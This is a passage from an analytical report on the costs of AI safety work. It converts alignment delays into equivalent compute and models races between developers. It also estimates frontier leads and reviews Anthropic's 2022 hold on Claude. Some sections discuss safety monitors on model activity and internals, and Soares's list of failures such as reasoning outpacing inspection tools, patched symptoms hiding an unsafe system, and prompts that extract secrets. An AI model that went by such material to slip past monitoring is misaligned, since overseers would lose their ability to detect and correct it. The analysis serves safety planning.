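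This 20% is much larger than 1.8%, but the two are shares of different totals. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing it monitors. The monitoring requirement covers RL training and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's stronger models, and all use of Astra with tools. If monitored inference made up half of OpenAI's computing, the overhead would add 10% to the total. If monitored inference made up a tenth, the overhead would add 2%. A spokesperson said that the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers.

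In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received that share. Six people familiar with the team's work said that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for processors, even though its total use never came close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI has since said the pledge was to AI safety work in general, not to that team.

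The promise was also hard to measure. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The pledge covered only compute "secured to date" in 2023, so the amount was fixed while OpenAI's computing power kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total is about 21,000 processors, or 1.2% of the 2025 total. OpenAI may have counted chips on order as secured, which would make the pledge larger, but its share of the total would have shrunk just as fast.

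Compute share does have some effect on how long research takes. Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. Researchers who wait for processors also lose weeks, which a larger share of compute would save.

### Can waiting be spread over many uses?

A developer pays the large cost of pretraining once, then post-trains several models from the same base and serves each to millions of people. That cost can be amortized, meaning divided among all those uses. Alignment training is also a one-off cost for each model, so it too becomes negligible per use.

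Safeguards that run with every answer don't. If a developer spends *P* on pretraining and *A* on alignment training, and the model then answers *N* requests with an additional safety cost of *m* each, the total per request (leaving out the ordinary cost of serving it) is

(*P* + *A*)/*N* + *m*

As *N* grows, the first part approaches zero while *m* stays the same. Suppose alignment training costs $2 million and the model answers 10 billion requests, so training costs 0.02 cents per request. If each request costs one cent to serve and monitoring adds 20%, monitoring costs 0.2 cents per request, ten times as much, so looking only at training budgets would miss most of the cost.

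There is a similar debate about capabilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that RL helps mainly by making longer outputs useful, which makes each use of the model more expensive. The reply is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The same would be true of monitoring. A 20% overhead might remain 20%, but the amount spent on it would fall with the total cost.

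Reusing a base model across releases can also make alignment a larger share of new compute. Suppose pretraining the base model takes 100 units of compute and each release needs two units of alignment training. On the first release, alignment is about 2% of the new compute. If the developer post-trains the same base again six months later, using eight units to improve its abilities, the two units of alignment are 20% of the new compute. The share rises because the second release needs no new pretraining, even though the amount of alignment training is the same.

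In an example from Leike, AI systems do alignment research for each new generation of models, and with unaligned systems this research would take 1% of the generation's development cost. If aligned systems need 1,000% more compute to do it, the research takes 1% × 11 = 11% of the development cost. A developer could afford that because it does the research only once per generation.

Waiting time can't be spread over a model's requests the way training compute can. If a model comes out three months late, every user gets it three months late, no matter how many users there are. Having more users raises the total loss, because more people go without a better model in the meantime.

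A developer can spread some of the delay over successive models, though. OpenAI reused data and code from its nine-month work on GPT-3 to produce later models more quickly. Building a method is therefore like pretraining, in that it takes a long time at first but later models can reuse part of the work. Testing has to be repeated for each new model, just as monitoring is repeated for each request.

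### Converting delay into compute

Developers already trade time for compute when they decide how long to train. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI also gives economic reasons to limit runs to about nine months. Within that limit, a developer willing to wait longer can train a larger model.

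To compare an alignment method's delay with its compute, both have to be in the same units. Hubinger wanted to know whether a team could afford a training procedure without losing its lead, and nobody can answer that from a percentage until they have turned it into months. Growth in compute gives a rough exchange rate. If the compute in leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year, a model that comes out *d* months late faces rivals that have had *d* months more growth. It is behind by the factor

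*F* = *g*^(*d*/12)

With *g* = 4 and a three-month delay, *F* is 4^(1/4), or about 1.41, so a rival's model would have 41% more compute. To go the other way and turn extra compute into a delay, rearrange the formula:

*d* = 12 × ln *F* / ln *g*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With *g* = 4, a 20% overhead is 12 × ln 1.2 / ln 4, or about 1.6 months.

The answer depends on which growth rate applies. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated November 2026). OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5 times a year, which may be closer to what the whole industry can sustain.

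Better algorithms add to all of these rates because they let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines compute and algorithmic efficiency in a measure called effective compute, which is how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. A model trained with twice the compute and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

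Estimates of algorithmic progress are fairly close together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, gives three. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025), estimates about threefold. This last figure measures the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, so it isn't quite the same quantity as the others. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and estimates about 3.5-fold.

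The last row of the table assumes that compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, for a combined 15-fold gain. The middle columns show how much more compute a rival's model would have after each delay.

| Growth per year | Two weeks | Three months | Nine months | A 20% overhead equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (new chips sold) | 4% | 26% | 99% | 2.4 months |
| 4× (OpenAI's computing power) | 5% | 41% | 183% | 1.6 months |
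| 5× (frontier training compute) | 6% | 50% | 234% | 1.4 months |
| 15× (with better algorithms) | 11% | 97% | 662% | 0.8 months |

When effective compute grows faster, a delay puts a developer further behind in compute, and a compute overhead takes less time to make up. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer makes up for a 20% overhead in about 25 days, but a three-month delay leaves its model with about half the effective compute of its rivals' newest models.

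The true figure for late 2026 could be even higher. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. If the doubled pace applies to effective compute, the yearly growth factor is squared, from 15 to 225. A three-month delay then puts a model behind by a factor of 3.9, and a 20% overhead is equivalent to only 12 days of delay.

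The acceleration figure in that calculation is very uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The 15-fold row is a safer basis for comparison.

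There are also reasons to use a lower figure. Epoch AI found that the most capable models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 mostly used less than three times its training compute, because the models with the most compute weren't always the best. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year, and at that rate a three-month delay is equivalent to about 12% more compute. Most of the improvement in those years came from better methods, so a fair comparison would give algorithms a larger factor and compute a smaller one.

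### When the conversion goes wrong

The formula assumes that the delayed model doesn't improve while everything else does. That is roughly true of a model that has finished pretraining, since developers add little to it during testing. A delay before pretraining sets a developer back less, because new chips keep arriving. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that starts three months late can train with about 41% more compute than it had planned. Its model comes out late, but is no smaller than those its rivals start at the same time. The developer still loses three months of having a better model to sell and to use in its own research.

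For the developer itself to fall behind by the full amount, the delay also has to stop the whole project. If compute grows fivefold a year, a model that waits three months for release will face competitors with 50% more compute. But if work on its successor stops for only two weeks, the successor is just 6% behind. The table therefore shows how far the delayed product falls behind, and the developer can fall behind by much less in later generations.

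Algorithmic progress complicates this further because it also depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats algorithmic progress as the product of experiments that need compute. It finds that if compute grew half as fast, AI's time horizon (the length of the tasks that models can complete) would also grow half as fast. Under these assumptions, a hold on everything that uses the chips stops progress in both compute and algorithms, while a hold on one finished model leaves the experiments running, so the developer's algorithms keep improving for the next one. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't fit these assumptions well, because progress there sped up without a matching increase in compute growth. The 2025 forecast explicitly sets aside the possibility of progress driven by software alone.

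A pause could also waste money on idle chips, but chips rarely have to sit idle. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $137 million a day. If everything stopped for two weeks, the company would waste $1.9 billion. If only research stopped, and research still took half the total, it would waste about $960 million. If only final training runs stopped, and they took the same share of spending as in 2024, it would waste about $90 million. All three estimates assume that nobody used the freed chips. During its 2026 pause in RL training, OpenAI used some of the compute for the work the pause was for, running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

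A developer can also absorb a compute overhead by training for longer. The table converts a 20% overhead into 1.4 months, which is how long the developer would wait, at fivefold growth, for 20% more compute to become normal. If the developer instead extended a 60-day run by 20%, it would take 72 days, a delay of 12 days rather than 41. For any run shorter than about seven months, extending the run is quicker than waiting, although it also delays the cluster's next job. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in less than two months, and for a run of that length the conversion overstates the delay by more than a factor of three.

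Finally, a delay loses the leader ground only if its rivals keep advancing. They may slow down when the leader does, because some of them learn from its models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute and guesses that training on the leaders' outputs makes the gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A leader that holds back a model also withholds those outputs, so it loses less ground to imitators than to a rival with its own research and enough chips.

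On the other hand, followers can quickly catch up to a fixed capability level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 60-fold a year. At that rate, after a three-month delay, a follower could match the delayed model with about a third of the compute it would have needed before the delay. The estimate depends on subjective weights for different capability levels and is far above the other estimates. It also concerns levels that somebody has already reached, so it would be wrong to use 60 as the leaders' growth rate.

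### Long waits and short ones

Despite these problems, the conversion is good enough to tell large differences from small ones. At fivefold annual growth, InstructGPT's 1.8% of additional compute equals four days of growth, while OpenAI's nine-month pipeline equals 234% more compute. Much of that time wasn't strictly due to alignment, but suppose alignment alone delayed a finished model for a tenth of it, about 27 days. That delay would equal 13% more compute, seven times the share that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

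The feedback-heavy method described at the beginning of this report is a clearer case. At fivefold growth, its 85 days of development are equivalent to 45% more compute, although it used only 1% more. Anyone choosing by share of compute would pick it over the compute-heavy method, which took ten days, and would end up much further behind.

Developers sometimes seem to treat time as scarcer than compute, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5. Epoch AI, inferring the company's reasons from outside, thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it wanted to use new post-training techniques. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data, which both take time. Competitors were ahead in coding, so OpenAI probably chose a smaller model that it could finish by August 2025. This post-training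 was mostly for ability, but alignment training also needs experiments and data. When post-training was 1% of the total, developers could afford the compute for ten times as much, but learning to use that compute well took longer.

A short delay can set a developer back less than a compute overhead does. The outside tests in the previous section lasted between three days and three weeks. If compute grows fivefold a year, those delays are equivalent to between 1% and 10% more compute, even if the whole project stops for them. A 20% overhead on a monitored run is a bigger loss than the longest of those tests if the developer keeps its schedule and accepts less training. If the developer extends a 60-day run instead, the overhead adds 12 days, while four of the nine testers in that section's table had eight days or less.

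A developer can therefore convert a method's compute share into days and compare them with the days the method adds to the critical path. At fivefold growth, a 1% share is worth about two days, 5% about 11 days, and 20% about 41 days, or less if the developer can extend a short run. A method that has a small compute share but needs several rounds of human feedback will almost always add more days than its share is worth. Automated monitoring can have a large share and add almost no waiting. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and then expects staff to stop the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. The compute share of such monitoring would be worth more days than the delay it causes, unless false alarms stopped important runs for weeks in total.

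## When does a delay decide a race?

Converting a delay into compute shows how far a late model is behind its rivals. Whether that gap matters depends on what the rivals can do while they are ahead. Kokotajlo described three futures in which the answer differs, though he didn't claim they were the most likely.

In a FOOM scenario, an AI system reaches some level of performance and then improves very quickly while its costs collapse, all inside one company. Whoever benefits from the improvement gains enough power to control the future. Under these conditions, a project that arrives 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price.

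In a gradual economic takeover, the world economy speeds up over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it, but nobody holds most of the power. The AI designs that best combine performance with low cost become the most popular and shape the future. A delay of 100 days hardly matters. In what Kokotajlo called the final conflict, factions spend almost a decade competing through propaganda and alliances. Clever strategy wins, so each faction wants the most capable AI advisers and worries much less about their price.

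These futures differ in whether being first brings an advantage that followers can't undo. Under FOOM, the race is over before the better system is finished. In the other two futures, a latecomer can still win customers or advise a government.

The best alignment method therefore depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo thought that iterated distillation and amplification, which trains AI systems to imitate people and then scales them up, could be ready fairly early but would cost more and perform worse. Neither drawback would matter much under FOOM, because the system only has to pass the threshold and investors would probably pay for a project that could reach it. In a gradual takeover he preferred value learning, because there would be time to get it right.

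He didn't want a race where dates don't matter, either. With enough time, many designs would appear, and small differences in cost and performance would decide the outcome. That would favour developers who sacrifice things people value for efficiency. He suggested hoping for moderate competition over dates.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build a very powerful AI and only the first to finish wins. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

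A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. When *µ* is large, the teams' capabilities differ by much more than that, so dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They found a different one for each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In all three, the formula for safety is capped at 1.

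If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also costs it ε/*n*, because it is now more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

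*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, a similar calculation gives

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

If the teams know everyone's capability, the top team always wins, and its safety depends on its margin Δ over the second team:

*s* = Δ/*e*

To win, the second team would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *s* = Δ/*e*, the second team does just as well by letting the leader win. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would do better by lowering its own safety level enough to win.

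Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, where Team A has a capability of 0.8 and Team B has 0.5. A wins in all three of the following cases, but it chooses a lower safety level as the teams learn more. With no information, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If each also knows the other's capability, A chooses 0.3 and the chance is 70%. B could then match A only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain if B won.

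Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | *µ* | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity and a larger *µ* always reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster in such a race is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that race, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

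In the model, the race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they have that information. If enmity is low, though, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only your own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that developers publish benchmark scores with every release. The practical suggestions (merging teams, building trust, and agreeing to take more precautions than teams would at equilibrium) depend less on teams lacking this information.

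The model does not represent time; it subtracts each team's safety level from its capability in a single step. To read it as a race against time, suppose complete safety takes 12 months and one point of capability is worth a 12-month head start. Team A is then 3.6 months ahead. With full information and maximum enmity, a leader spends exactly its lead on safety, so Team A spends 3.6 months, or 30% of the time complete safety takes. At *e* = 0.5 it would spend 7.2 months, twice its lead, because Team B would rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win recklessly.

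This translation shows how much the subtraction leaves out. Under the subtraction, 3.6 months of a 12-month job provides 30% of the safety, but a team that stops an evaluation early may have learned almost nothing. Teams in the model can't do safety work in parallel with other work, speed it up with more staff, or react when a rival slips. The model also has only one finish, so a one-off lag and a slower cycle have the same effect. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarizes later work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, has actors split their spending between safety and performance, which is closer to a real budget but still counts only money.

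Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI decides the outcome. We can therefore use their model to study how a decisive race affects caution, but not to determine whether a given race is decisive.

### The tax changes as AI improves

In that model, complete safety takes a fixed investment. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) instead treats the safety investment a technology needs as a function of how capable it is. Some problems are "once-and-done", such as repairing garbled signals, because engineers who have error-correcting codes can keep using them with little extra effort. Others are ongoing, such as computer security, where each change in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them.

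Many problems take a large effort to find the main solution, then a smaller amount of continuing work. For these problems, the safety tax, measured as safety investment divided by capability investment, typically rises to a peak and later falls towards a long-run level. Suppose a developer has put 100 researcher-months into capability and needs 10 for safety, a tax of 10%. By the time it has put 200 into capability, it might need 60 for safety, or 30%. By 1,000, it might need only 80, or 8%, because it has already solved the hardest part.

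Cotton-Barratt thinks the extra work needed to make AI safe will probably peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, a developer that gets through today's releases with a week or two of outside testing can't infer that this will be enough later. It would need its largest lead around the peak, but might have used it up by then.

He also drew separate curves for different levels of acceptable risk. These curves may be far apart for a poorly understood technology such as AI, so two developers could both follow the theory correctly and still disagree widely about how long to wait. His units are dollars or researcher-months, which, like Leike's development tax, don't show how long the work takes.

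### How long are the leads?

A delay can make a developer lose first place only if it is longer than the developer's lead. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and counts the days from the release of each top-scoring model to the release of the next model that beats it. The longest lead was GPT-4's, which lasted 352 days from March 2023, and the second longest was OpenAI's o1's, at 98 days. For the 17 models that took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026, the median lead was about seven weeks.

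That count measures how long a single model leads, and a company can lead for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in a row. Any higher score also counts as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error.

ECI scores can also show how far apart companies are at a given time. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference of about a week. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 155.1, was about five months behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, at 148.9, was nearly 11 months behind it.

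These gaps are unreliable because Epoch AI refits the index as it adds benchmarks and models, which can move scores by several months' worth of progress. In its data from late May, the same Gemini model was only 2.7 points behind the same GPT model, or a bit over two months, though neither model had changed. A company couldn't use this index to tell whether a six-week delay would change its place in the race.

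Other groups have also measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* and an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover only hacking skills. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* separates public benchmarks from private ones.

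| Source | Models behind | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Average lag on the ECI |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Average daily lag on the ECI |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open-weight | 4–6 months (public), 8–10 (private) | 17 benchmarks |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | Tests in five fields, some not public |
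| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber | Closest earlier US model |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Cyber version of the ECI |
| Epoch AI | Chinese, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) | ECI |

Much of the spread comes from the methods. For each day in its window, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The test was generous, since an open-weight model passed if it won in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the gap grew from four months to six.

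CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions, to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as models released two months earlier. The two-month figure is probably too low, since the LessWrong comparison also found much larger gaps on private tests, where developers have less chance to tune their models to the questions.

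UK AISI found that the gap in cyber skills, which had been 6–10 months through most of 2025, had narrowed. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and closer to seven months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. UK AISI trusts the network comparison less because it has fewer networks than tasks. The narrowing may not last. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) placed Kimi K3, another new Chinese model, significantly below the latest frontier models.

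All of these figures compare public releases. Closed developers sometimes withhold their best models, so the lead that matters for research inside a company may be longer than any of these figures.

### Spending a lead on safety

If only first place matters, a developer that is *L* months ahead can spend up to *L* months on safety and still win. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) organizes its plans by how much time is available. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months and aims to hand work over to AI systems quickly, even if the result is "janky". Under Plan D, there is only a small team with limited compute inside a mostly unwilling company.

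*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) gives a wider range for Plan C, in which competitors overtake the leader in one to 12 months. It also expects the leader to be biased towards going ahead, and doesn't claim that the plan achieves a high degree of safety.

How long a leader can delay depends on which rival it is worried about. A company at the frontier in 2026 had a lead of perhaps four to eight months over the best open-weight models, enough for most of Plan C. But OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart on the ECI, so neither had time to spare against the other. Either of them would have lost first place by stopping all other work for a three-week outside evaluation. The 75-day delay of the feedback-heavy method would be longer than the seven-week median.

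This may be why Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) found executives and researchers who thought they couldn't safely slow down on their own, and who wanted governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. (A leader can also promise to pause only if its rivals do.)

Some developers may have to use up their lead even if they didn't plan to. In July 2017, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the list in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company that could have an AI improving itself within a year if it ignored the consequences, and asked what the company might discover that would force it to redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

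Many of his 17 entries involve a system that nobody built to be inspected. The company wants an alarm for dangerous thoughts, but the thoughts arise from many scattered parts of the system, or the system's internal language changes faster than the tools can track. The company wants to give the system a particular goal, but can't identify the right concept inside the system or connect it to whatever drives the system's behaviour. It also wants the system to ask people questions when unsure, but the questions are too subtle for people to understand, and building a translator takes months.

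Other problems appear only as the system grows. Parts that worked in balance can lose that balance, so that one dominates the others. Strangers can trick the system into revealing its secrets, so the company must spend months hardening it before using it in the outside world. The plan for using it might even turn out to be unsafe, and a new plan would need more retraining.

In all these cases the company has already noticed the problem and spends the time repairing it. Soares warned that removing the symptoms is much quicker than fixing the cause, and that a team that keeps removing symptoms will end up with an unsafe system that no longer shows warning signs. This is a good reason to expect that a leading company with a short lead will feel pressure to choose the quick repair, since it can look the same as the real one from outside.

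The list is weaker as evidence about how long a lead has to be. It gives no probabilities, and its firmest duration is "many months". Soares later described the list as narrow and said he expected an earlier and more embarrassing problem, in which developers glimpse hostile thoughts and have no idea how to fix them. The added recommendation of more than a year's lead is in line with Yudkowsky's 50% estimate for a project of two years or more. Since the start of 2023, only GPT-4's lead has come close to that.

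So far, monitoring has also gone better than the list might suggest. OpenAI already runs detectors on its models' internal activity as the models work, and today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. The harder entries, such as choosing a goal by pointing at a concept inside the system, still matter if developers come to need them.

### Why a late release may cost little

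The case against worrying about delay begins with Kokotajlo's second future, in which nobody can lock in a lead, so a follower can let others go first and win later on price. Some of the conditions for this already exist. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

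The savings were larger in UK AISI's tests. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get that far, so its cost isn't directly comparable.

Developers that release cheaper models later haven't taken over the market, though. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Customers evidently pay a lot for the newest models or for something that comes with them. Trust and access to chips also affect sales, so a lag of months can't explain the whole difference. But the figure is evidence against the idea that a developer can routinely release models half a year late and make up for it with lower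 prices.

The other argument for patience, that the public release date may be the wrong date to watch, seems stronger to me. A company can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and train the next model, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026. If it delays the release by two months and keeps working, it loses two months of sales but little or no research. It would appear to have lost its lead on the ECI, because the index only counts models that outsiders can test.

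This argument doesn't cover holds on internal use or repairs that occupy the engineers building the next model. It also doesn't address safety problems inside the company, where a model that staff use for research can do damage before its release.

### If AI does the research

Automated AI research could turn an ordinary race into something like FOOM. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once a company's models are good enough, and the leader reaches that point three months before its follower. In those three months, the leader makes progress that would have taken six months at the old speed, so the gap in capability doubles. The follower then gets the same speed-up and makes the same progress in three months, so the lead is still three months on the calendar.

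With a tenfold speed-up, the lead would still be three months, but the gap in capability would equal 30 months of progress at the old rate. Faster research therefore makes each month of lead or delay matter more, though it doesn't automatically give the leader more time. The danger is that the temporary gap becomes large enough for the leader to stop the follower permanently. A leader with more chips could also run more AI researchers and pull further ahead, but a follower that can copy the leader's methods would close the gap.

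The difference between release delays and research delays also grows if unreleased models do much of the research. Holding back a launch then matters even less relative to the rest of the business, and a three-month ban on internal use could prevent as much progress as years of waiting did before.

Faster research can also let the leader do more safety work within a short lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and needs nine months of safety work, of which one must proceed at human pace and eight can be sped up by AI. If AI makes that part four times faster, the total falls to 1 + 8/4 = 3 months, which just fits within the lead. If the human-paced part took four months, no speed-up of the rest would make the work fit. And if developers automate capability research first, as seems likely where progress is easier to score, they could need more safety work before they can do it any faster.

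OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents, but that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The gap between closed and open-weight models helps estimate roughly how much a delay would hurt defenders. UK AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. With a gap of four to seven months, a leader that keeps a new model from everyone for three months leaves defenders one to four months to prepare, if followers don't need the release to make progress. Giving trusted defenders early access during the hold would avoid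 most of that loss. They would still have to hurry, because fixes can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had built working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 per exploit.

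## How did developers weigh delayed launches from 2022 to 2025?

A developer that considers delaying a launch has to guess how its rivals will respond, and few developers have published their guesses. Anthropic has said that it kept its first Claude model from the public in 2022 because it feared starting a race.

### Claude in 2022

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the training of the first Claude to the spring of 2022. The company used it for safety research and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that training finished in the summer, about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Both dates could be right if Anthropic kept tuning the model after spring. Claude launched publicly in March 2023, so Anthropic held it back for between six months and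 a year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the decision to delay Claude's launch. In a podcast that NDTV reported on in February 2026, he explained that he had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. By his account, a couple of other companies could also see how powerful the models were becoming, so Claude wasn't a secret breakthrough.

Amodei thinks Anthropic's delay probably gained the world "a few months". On Perrigo's dates, the gain was at most about three months, because ChatGPT then started the race anyway. Anthropic launched Claude more than three months after ChatGPT, and fear of starting a race can't explain that part of the delay. Some of that time probably went into turning a research model into a product, but Anthropic hasn't given a breakdown.

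Perrigo estimated that delaying Claude likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei said the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Both judgements assume that Claude would have had something like ChatGPT's success. Anthropic had about 50 employees at the time, so it might have struggled to serve millions of users.

Anthropic remained technically competitive despite delaying Claude's release. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable public model at the time. Research continued during the delay because Anthropic's staff could work with Claude throughout. But the company lost its chance to make the first chatbot that most people tried, and a better model two years later couldn't restore that.

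Many people who worked on AI safety took Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as evidence that it would put safety ahead of money, according to Perrigo. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signal" for an action that shows a company's intentions because the company gives something up by taking it. But Anthropic didn't describe the hold publicly until March 2023, when it was already deploying Claude, so the hold couldn't reassure OpenAI in 2022. It could still impress customers and recruits afterwards.

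Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both would do better if they both cooperated. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI was also holding back its strongest model, partly for the same reason.

### GPT-4 and the forecast of a race

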